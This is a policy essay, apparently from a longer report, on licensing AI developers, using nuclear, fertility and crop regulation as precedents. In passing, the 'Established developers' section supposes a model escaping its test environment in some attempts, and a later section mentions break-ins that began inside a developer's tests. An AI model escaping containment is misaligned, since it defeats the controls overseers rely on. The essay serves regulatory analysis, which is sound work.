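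This is a serious objection, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for every company. If a safety case costs $20 million to prepare, that is 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $5 billion and 20% for one with revenue of $100 million. Delay is a bigger problem, because a start-up that spends $30 million a month would use up $270 million during a nine-month wait, while an established company could rely on sales of its previous model.

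Supporters of licensing usually answer concerns about competition by saying that small companies would be exempt. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties start at a much higher threshold. These thresholds protect companies that build applications or smaller models, but they do less for a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier. It will eventually cross the threshold and have to meet rules that its older rivals did not face when they were small.

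The companies' motives are harder to judge. amuse cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists backed provisions in the FRONTIER Act, but a company may support a rule because it is sensible, because it hurts rivals, or both. In September, Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His complaint is nearly the opposite of Sacks's, because rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them from competition.

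The provisions are better evidence of whether the proposals favour Anthropic. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new law, and wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, neither of which would make things easier for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that federal law could override state law on frontier safety, but only if the federal law were at least as strong as the company's own proposals. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would more clearly benefit the largest developers, although small companies would also save on legal advice by having one set of rules to follow.

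Accountability can reduce the advantage of incumbents. Established developers learn what a regulator wants through years of meetings, while newcomers have to rely on what it publishes. Clear criteria, reasons for earlier decisions, fixed deadlines and an affordable appeal would therefore help newcomers more than incumbents. The objection that licensing favours incumbents is much stronger against a licensing body that works in private than against one that explains its decisions.

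If a licence requires developers to be able to withdraw their models, developers of open-weight models cannot comply, however open the licensing procedure is. This would favour companies that sell access through their own servers. Legislators might decide that the risk justifies this, but they should acknowledge the effect on competition if they do.

### What each text leaves unsaid

In the table, "unsaid" means that the text, or the published accounts of it, do not settle the point.

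| Scheme | What needs approval | Who decides | Reasons | Public record | Who can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework (2023) | Developers of advanced or high-risk models | An independent body; members unsaid | Unsaid | Database of models and incidents | People harmed can sue; appeals unsaid |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Nothing | The developer; a board approves regulations | None for individual models | Redacted safety protocols and audits | The Attorney General can sue |
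| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Deployment, which requires taking part in tests | The Energy Department tests; power to refuse unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| ControlAI's American plan | Training, computing and applications | Commissioners and an expert board; which prevails unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Nothing by default, but the government can block training, use or release | An authorised body; members unsaid | Unsaid | Serious incidents | Unsaid |
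| FRONTIER Act (2026) | The private verifiers | Commerce licenses verifiers, which assess developers | Unsaid | Developers' safety frameworks | Developers, within limits; objectors unsaid |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing | The developer | None for releases | Safety frameworks and official yearly reports | The state can seek penalties |
| White House accord (2026) | Nothing | The developer and its board | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |
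| EU AI Act | Nothing, but the Commission can restrict or recall | The Commission, through its AI Office | For formal decisions only | List of models with systemic risk | Developers in court; others mainly by complaint |
| China's Interim Measures | Public services that could influence opinion | The CAC | Unsaid | List of accepted services | Users can report breaches; challenges to acceptances unsaid |

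## How the trust problem changes with the applicant

Most of these schemes sort developers by size or computing power and otherwise treat them alike. But a licensing body's task depends a good deal on who is applying. Suppose Ferrant's model had come from a start-up, a university, a company in Shenzhen or the Ministry of Defence, with the same test results. The body would still need to know how much of the evidence it could verify before approving the model, whether it could undo the approval, and whom the public could hold to account if the model did harm.

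### Whom people trust to develop AI

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 poll of UK adults, 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public's interest, compared with 59% for the government and 69% for social media companies. Trust in public bodies is also low on AI in particular. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40% of more than 2,000 UK adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought that AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it.

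People trust universities and armed forces more, though the surveys that include them are older. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted to develop AI in the public's best interests. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and 49% said the same of the US military. A 2023 survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG found that 76–82% of people had confidence in their national universities, research institutions and defence organisations, while about a third lacked confidence in governments and companies.

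A regulator can check a university's work fairly easily and can hardly check a military's at all, yet the American public gave the two almost the same score. People were probably judging each institution as a whole. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Infographic of key findings from the tracker survey*, which covers the UK government's survey on data and AI, also reports that people's trust in an organisation to use data for society's benefit depends on their overall trust in it. O'Neill would object that an army may be excellent at defending a country but have no experience of keeping an AI model under control.

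### Tests of fitness and record

Licensing bodies usually assess the applicant as well as its product. The US Atomic Energy Act lets the nuclear regulator, the NRC, ask about a company's technical and financial qualifications, its character and its citizenship. Under UK fertility law, every licence names a "person responsible", and the regulator, the HFEA, must be satisfied that this person's character, qualifications and experience suit them to supervise the work.

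A fitness test for AI developers could use the same elements. Inspectors could ask a developer to shut down a running model while they watched, which would be better evidence of its competence than a written plan. They could check whether it had enough money to keep its model weights secure if sales collapsed, and find out who could overrule its head of safety. They could also compare its past statements to regulators, customers and investors with the facts that later emerged.

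That last check may be the most revealing, but a bad result need not disqualify a company permanently. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC held hearings on whether the operator's management was competent and honest enough to restart the undamaged reactor at the same site. In 1984 the operator pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over its leak tests before the accident. The NRC allowed the restart the following year, after the owners set up a new operating company and replaced many of the managers.

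A clean record is weak evidence of a developer's trustworthiness, as it is of a private verifier's. If a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be as high as 14% per release, at 95% confidence. After only five such releases, the upper limit is 45%. A newcomer has no record, but an established company's record does not prove much either. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they give better evidence of risk if the company reports them.

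"Character" is also so vague that a minister could use it against a company whose owner had criticised the government. A statute should therefore list the facts that count, such as convictions, false statements to a regulator and breaches of earlier licences, and require the licensing body to publish which of them it relied on.

### Established developers

A large developer can submit thousands of test results, incident records from earlier models and testimony from experienced staff, but it chooses most of this evidence itself. Suppose its model escapes from a test environment in 2% of attempts. A batch of 50 attempts has about a 36% chance of containing no escapes, so a company that ran three batches would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one clean batch, which it could submit without falsifying any results.

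Medicines regulators had the same problem with clinical trials. Since 2007, American law has required companies to register most drug trials at the start and report the results later, which makes it harder to hide disappointing results. An AI licensing body could require developers to register each important safety test before running it and to submit every result.

Withdrawing a large developer's licence is legally simple, but it would disrupt everyone who relied on the model, and the company would point this out to ministers. On the other hand, the public knows whom to blame, and the company has directors a committee can summon and assets a court can seize.

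Publishing the reasons for licensing decisions probably helps most when the applicant is a large company, because outsiders can compare them with the reasons given to smaller rivals and look for favouritism. Lay members would find favouritism harder to spot, since they see one application at a time and may not know what staff agreed with the company in earlier meetings.

### Newcomers and the Oklo refusal

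Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied to the NRC in March 2020 to build a small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. It was the first advanced-reactor application the agency had accepted for this kind of licence. The application had large gaps, and the NRC could have declined to review it. Instead, the agency created a special two-step process in which Oklo would supply the missing information over about five months before the full review.

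The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) traces the application's failure to two questions that were never resolved: what the worst credible accident was, and which parts of the reactor were essential to safety. Oklo asserted that it needed no specially qualified safety equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material, but did not explain its reasoning in enough detail. The staff held public meetings, examined internal documents and sent written questions. Oklo asked for a pause in December 2020, then submitted two reports in July 2021 that the staff found too conceptual to review. Its revised versions added nothing of substance. The NRC refused the application on 6 January 2022, almost 22 months after receiving it.

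The refusal was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again. GAIN's *NRC Denies Oklo Combined License Application* (2022), a notice from a US programme that helps nuclear companies, stresses that the NRC had made no finding about the reactor's safety. Oklo told the magazine POWER that its application had been the first of its kind and that everyone had many new things to learn. This is a fair point, but Oklo also chose, according to the letter, to hold very limited discussions with the staff before applying.

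Anyone can check both accounts because the NRC keeps the application, Oklo's later submissions and the refusal letter on a public page, *Combined License Application Documents for Aurora*. An investor could see that Oklo had failed to answer questions, which does not mean its design was dangerous. The next start-up could learn what the NRC expects. The FDA did not publish its refusal letters, so patients and rival drug companies could not learn from them.

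Good reasons cannot give a newcomer a record, however, so it needs a low-risk way to earn one. A licensing body could first let a start-up sell its model to 10,000 users for six months, then to a million if the incident reports were satisfactory. Approval is easy to reverse while the company is small. The main weakness of this approach is that a start-up may go bankrupt after an accident and leave its victims with nobody to sue, so the licence should require insurance and a plan for securing or deleting the weights if the company closes. Public reporting is the most useful of the four devices here, because each stage produces evidence that the body and everyone else can use at the next.

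### Developers that publish their weights

Crop trials can lead to irreversible releases. Monsanto tested a wheat that tolerated its weedkiller in American fields between 1998 and 2005, then abandoned the project without selling the seed. In 2013 wheat with the same trait turned up on a farm in Oregon. Japan and South Korea suspended some imports, and the US Department of Agriculture closed its investigation without establishing how the wheat had got there. In 2014 more turned up at a university research site in Montana where trials had ended 11 years earlier.

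Unlike the wheat permits, a licence to publish a model's weights would allow the spread itself, and weights spread more easily than wheat. The licensing body therefore has to assess both the original model and what a skilled outsider could turn it into. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried a version of this by training a copy to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it in biology and hacking. They judged that the copy still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. The method is sensible, but it measures only what one team could do with the techniques of 2025, and the weights will still be available when better techniques exist.

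The developer remains accountable for the decision to publish, but it is much less clear who should be accountable when someone misuses an altered copy that has passed between several people.

When an applicant plans to release a model's weights, challenging the decision helps most, but only if it happens before release. An appeal a week later could establish that the licensing body had made a mistake and still change nothing. A statute could require a gap of perhaps 60 days between the published decision and the release, so that security-cleared reviewers could try to break the safeguards and objectors could go to a tribunal. But once the weights are public, any competent researcher can repeat the body's tests, so outsiders can judge the decision better than one about a closed model, although they can do less about it.

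### Foreign developers

American nuclear law long treated foreign ownership as a reason to refuse a licence, whatever the quality of the reactor. UniStar, a joint venture between France's EDF and the American company Constellation, applied in 2007 to build a French-designed reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. EDF bought out its partner in 2010. World Nuclear News' *Ownership issues block Unistar licence* reports that several environmental groups then argued that the law barred a foreign-owned applicant. A licensing board agreed in August 2012, and the commissioners upheld its ruling the following March, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects Calvert Cliffs challenge* (2013). Neither decision required evidence that EDF was hostile or incompetent.

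Congress relaxed this bar in 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) lists 37 countries whose governments, companies and citizens may own American reactors, if the NRC finds that the licence would not endanger national security or public health and safety. The list consists of India and 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Turkey, also an OECD member, is excluded because the United States had imposed sanctions on its defence procurement agency. The exceptions took effect on 7 July 2026.

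The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* argues that the near-automatic bar had held back investment, and supports judging the security risk case by case. That approach is fairer to a company like EDF, but its outcomes are harder to predict. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the rule does not settle how the NRC will treat an eligible company with investors from countries outside the list. An AI regulator would often face that question, since large developers raise money all over the world.

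Ownership was the only problem at Calvert Cliffs, because the reactor would have stood in Maryland, where inspectors could visit it and order the operators to shut it down. A foreign AI developer may keep its servers, staff and money abroad. If it has £2 million in the UK and the licensing body fines it £50 million, the body could not force it to pay most of the fine.

Other regulators have found partial answers. The EU's AI Act requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before offering a general-purpose model there. American drug law goes further by letting the FDA treat a foreign factory's medicines as adulterated, and stop them at the border, if the factory refuses an inspection. A British licensing body could likewise refuse any model whose developer would not admit inspectors, and require a deposit large enough to pay a fine. It would still need cloud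 companies and app stores to block access, and some users would get round the block. The cyber bill may soon give ministers some power to inspect foreign firms, but that power would be of little use against a company that refused to answer questions.

The body could also rely on tests by the developer's home regulator. This would save work, but people who distrust that foreign regulator would not be reassured by a licence based on its tests. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

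### Universities and public laboratories

Anyone who wants to grow genetically modified plants outdoors in England, other than certain gene-edited ones, needs the environment secretary's consent. An expert committee advises on each application, and a public register records the results. The same rules apply to a multinational company and a public institute, and the institute does not necessarily get an easier reception. In 2012 Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute in Hertfordshire, planted wheat designed to repel aphids, and campaigners threatened to pull it up. Fencing and security cost about £2.2 million, three times as much as the research. In 2015 the scientists reported that the wheat had not repelled aphids in the field.

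A company might have kept quiet about that result, but academic scientists earn their reputations by publishing, so a licensing body can usually verify more about a university's work than about anyone else's. Public researchers are also useful for checking companies' products. Between 1999 and 2003, they tested biotechnology companies' herbicide-tolerant crops on farms across Britain. Two of the three spring-sown crops left less food for wildlife than ordinary varieties did, and the government then opposed growing those two the way they had been grown in the trials.

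Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, but public laboratories are approaching some of the proposed licensing thresholds. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. ControlAI's plan would require a licence from 10²⁵ operations. The Swiss team published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, so outsiders could examine almost everything about the model, but nobody could recall it.

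Public applicants also have financial motives. In British fertility treatment, private clinics, NHS clinics and research groups all need licences under the same Act. In the Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Winston said that private clinics sell for several hundred million pounds, although their equipment is worth about £15 million at best. He said that the NHS makes a profit from IVF too, and Baroness Gerada, a GP, recalled NHS clinics that had used fees from paying patients to subsidise poorer patients. A university with a valuable patent, or with a professor who has founded a company, has similar financial motives.

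Lay members matter most when a university applies. The specialists on the panel will often be the applicant's former students, co-authors or rivals. Winston blamed jealous rivals for his bad inspection, but a panel of his friends would have been no better. Someone from outside the field can at least ask whether the panel would accept the same evidence from a company.

### When the state judges its own projects

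The US Energy Department has regulated its own reactors since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975. For decades these were a handful of research and weapons-related reactors on government land. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to approve at least three experimental reactors built by private companies, with the goal of all three sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The department, which chose 11 projects, therefore had to judge the safety of reactors that the President had told it to approve.

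Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, reports that officials then rewrote more than a dozen of the department's internal safety orders, cutting over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. They shared the new versions with the companies but not the public. They dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit. They also removed the requirement for a named engineer in charge of each critical safety system, and replaced seven security directives totaling over 500 pages with one of 23 pages. The law allowed this without consultation because the orders are internal directives.

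Some of the cuts may have been reasonable. Kathryn Huff, who used to run the department's nuclear energy office, told Brumfiel that the exposure principle was worth reconsidering, because operators had often applied it too strictly. But she objected to the secrecy, and could not see why the public had to wait to see the new rules if officials could show them to the companies.

About 30 departmental experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed the designs. Each company also had a "concierge team" to speed up its application, whose members reported directly to the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright. Wright sat on the board of Oklo, one of the companies, until he took office in 2025. A separate regulator exists partly to keep such ties away from the decision, though this one does not show that anyone favoured Oklo. The department was also short of reviewers, and NPR (2025) saw an email asking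 universities for volunteers.

Journalists started the public discussion, and the department posted the orders online a month after the first story. It told NPR this in reply to a freedom of information request (NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026)), and said it had modernised its process while maintaining safety and security standards. Companies were already building to the new rules by the time the department published them.

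The programme met its deadline. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) lists four reactors that had started a chain reaction by 4 July, and Oklo's small Groves reactor in Texas followed in August. In November the department cleared Groves for unrestricted operation. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* defends the approach, pointing out that these are test machines, many running at zero or low power. It argues that past projects went wrong when the first real test of a design was also the first commercial plant. This is a good argument for a separate route for prototypes, but it does not explain why the rules for that route had to be secret.

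Oklo is also using the department's route for Aurora, which the NRC had turned down. Nuclear News' *Oklo secures DOE PDSA approval* (2026) reports that in June the department approved the project's preliminary safety analysis, the third of four steps. The design has changed since 2022 and is now far larger, so the department did not simply reverse the NRC's refusal. Still, after failing to satisfy the NRC, Oklo can now seek approval from the department, which is less open.

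A lenient approval can also affect the ordinary regulator's later review. Trump's order told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy or Defense Departments had already addressed. The NRC's final rule of October 2026 is more careful. It lets companies reuse evidence from government projects, but they must still meet every requirement and identify how the commercial plant differs from the prototype, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Opponents quoted by FedScoop worry that some of this evidence will be classified. If it is, people near a commercial reactor may not be able to see part of the case for its safety.

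Military AI would be even harder to check. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the UK, the regulator that oversees nuclear submarine reactors is part of the Ministry of Defence. The same arrangement for AI would let officials with clearance see everything, but the public would have to rely on the ministry's assessment of itself.

None of the four devices is enough here. Published reasons would omit the most important facts, and few outsiders could learn enough to bring a challenge. The best available substitute is probably a panel of cleared inspectors from outside the ministry, reporting to a parliamentary committee that already handles secrets, such as the Intelligence and Security Committee. The law could at least require the government to publish how many models the panel had examined and how often a minister had overruled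 it. A determined government could still ignore the panel, but the committee's members would know that it had.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer may never sell its most capable model and may instead use it internally to write code, run experiments and design the next model. A regulator that licenses only sales would not learn that such a model existed, and there would be no customers or journalists using it who could report problems. Internal use can still cause harm, since the break-ins of July 2026 began inside a developer's own tests.

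The HFEA offers a precedent for licensing such work. An embryo research laboratory with no patients must still apply for a licence and admit inspectors, because the research itself concerns the public, whether or not anyone buys the result. California's SB 53 takes a small step in this direction. It requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summaries to the state, but the public does not see them.

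The licensing body would have to find these models before it could assess them. It could require developers to declare every training run above a threshold and ask cloud companies to report large purchases of computing power, which would expose most undeclared runs. It could then suspend a licence and stop the model's work within hours. But if the model had already helped to design a better one, suspension would not erase the knowledge gained from that work, so approval is less reversible than it looks.

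Public reporting is the most useful device for this applicant, starting with the fact that the model exists. A register could record Ferrant's use of an unreleased model for AI research, the date of the body's last inspection and the number of serious incidents. None of this would help a rival much. Without this information, the public would have no way of knowing about the risk it bore from a model it could not use.

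### Which device helps whom

| Applicant | Evidence before approval | Undoing an approval | Who answers to the public | Most useful device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large established developer | Plentiful, but the company selects it | Possible, at a high cost to users | Its directors | Open reasons |
| New entrant | Scarce | Easy while it is small | Its founders, if it stays solvent | Public reporting on a staged licence |
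| Open-weight developer | Good for the original, weak for altered copies | Impossible | The developer, but rarely those who alter the model | Challenge before release |
| Foreign developer | Whatever it agrees to show | Only by blocking access | A local representative, if the law requires one | None without legal reach |
| University or public laboratory | Usually the fullest | Possible unless it publishes the weights | Its governing body and funders | Lay members |
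| State or military | Complete for officials, secret from others | Legally possible, politically hard | Ministers | None; a cleared outside panel helps somewhat |
| Developer with an internal model | None unless it must declare the model | Use can stop, but the results remain | Its directors | Public reporting |

Many applicants belong in two rows. A Chinese company that publishes its weights is both a foreign developer and an open-weight one, which is the worst combination for a British licensing body. The body cannot inspect the company, and if it refuses a licence, anyone in Britain can still download the model from a site abroad. It could protect British hospitals and banks from the model's faults by stopping them from using it, but it could do almost nothing about a criminal who wanted the model for an attack. Only an agreement with the country where the developer trains its models would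 help much, and diplomats would have to negotiate that.

### One standard or several

The argument for a single standard is that an attack does the same harm whether a company, a university or a ministry trained the model. Equal treatment is also easier to defend in court and harder to exploit. If universities faced lighter rules, a company could fund a professor to apply on its behalf. Crop law and fertility law both base their main requirements on the activity, and neither exempts an applicant for being a public body.

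The opposing argument is that the same requirements affect applicants differently. A rule requiring five years of incident data would exclude every newcomer. If a regulator required the same public file from a ministry as from a company, it would either expose secrets or, more likely, accept a file with no useful information.

Much of this disagreement goes away if the law sets one limit on acceptable risk and lets the evidence needed to meet it vary by applicant. Suppose a dangerous flaw in a model would eventually cause £1 billion of damage, but the licensing body could shut a closed model down after a tenth of that. A 2% chance of such a flaw then means an average loss of £2 million. For an open-weight model, which nobody can shut down, the same chance means an average loss of £20 million. If the limit were £2 million, the open-weight developer would have to show that the chance of a flaw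 was no more than 0.2%, while the closed model's developer would only have to show that it was no more than 2%.

Open-weight developers would reply that this counts only the harm, and that publishing a model's weights brings benefits a closed model cannot match. They may be right. Ministers could accept more risk in return for those benefits, as long as they announced it as a political choice and did not leave assessors to relax the tests quietly.

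Penalties also need to vary with the applicant. If the HFEA could fine clinics, a fine on an investor-owned clinic would fall mainly on its owners. The same fine on an NHS clinic would take money from patients' care, and a fine on a government department would only move public money from one account to another. For public applicants, the penalty should fall on a named official, who could lose the authority to run the project.

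The licensing body should treat applicants differently only on the basis of facts that an outsider could check, such as whether inspectors can enter the site or whether the developer can switch the model off. It should not create a class of "trusted developers" with lighter rules. Companies would work hard to join the class, and the licensing body would be reluctant to expel one because that would mean admitting it had trusted the wrong company.
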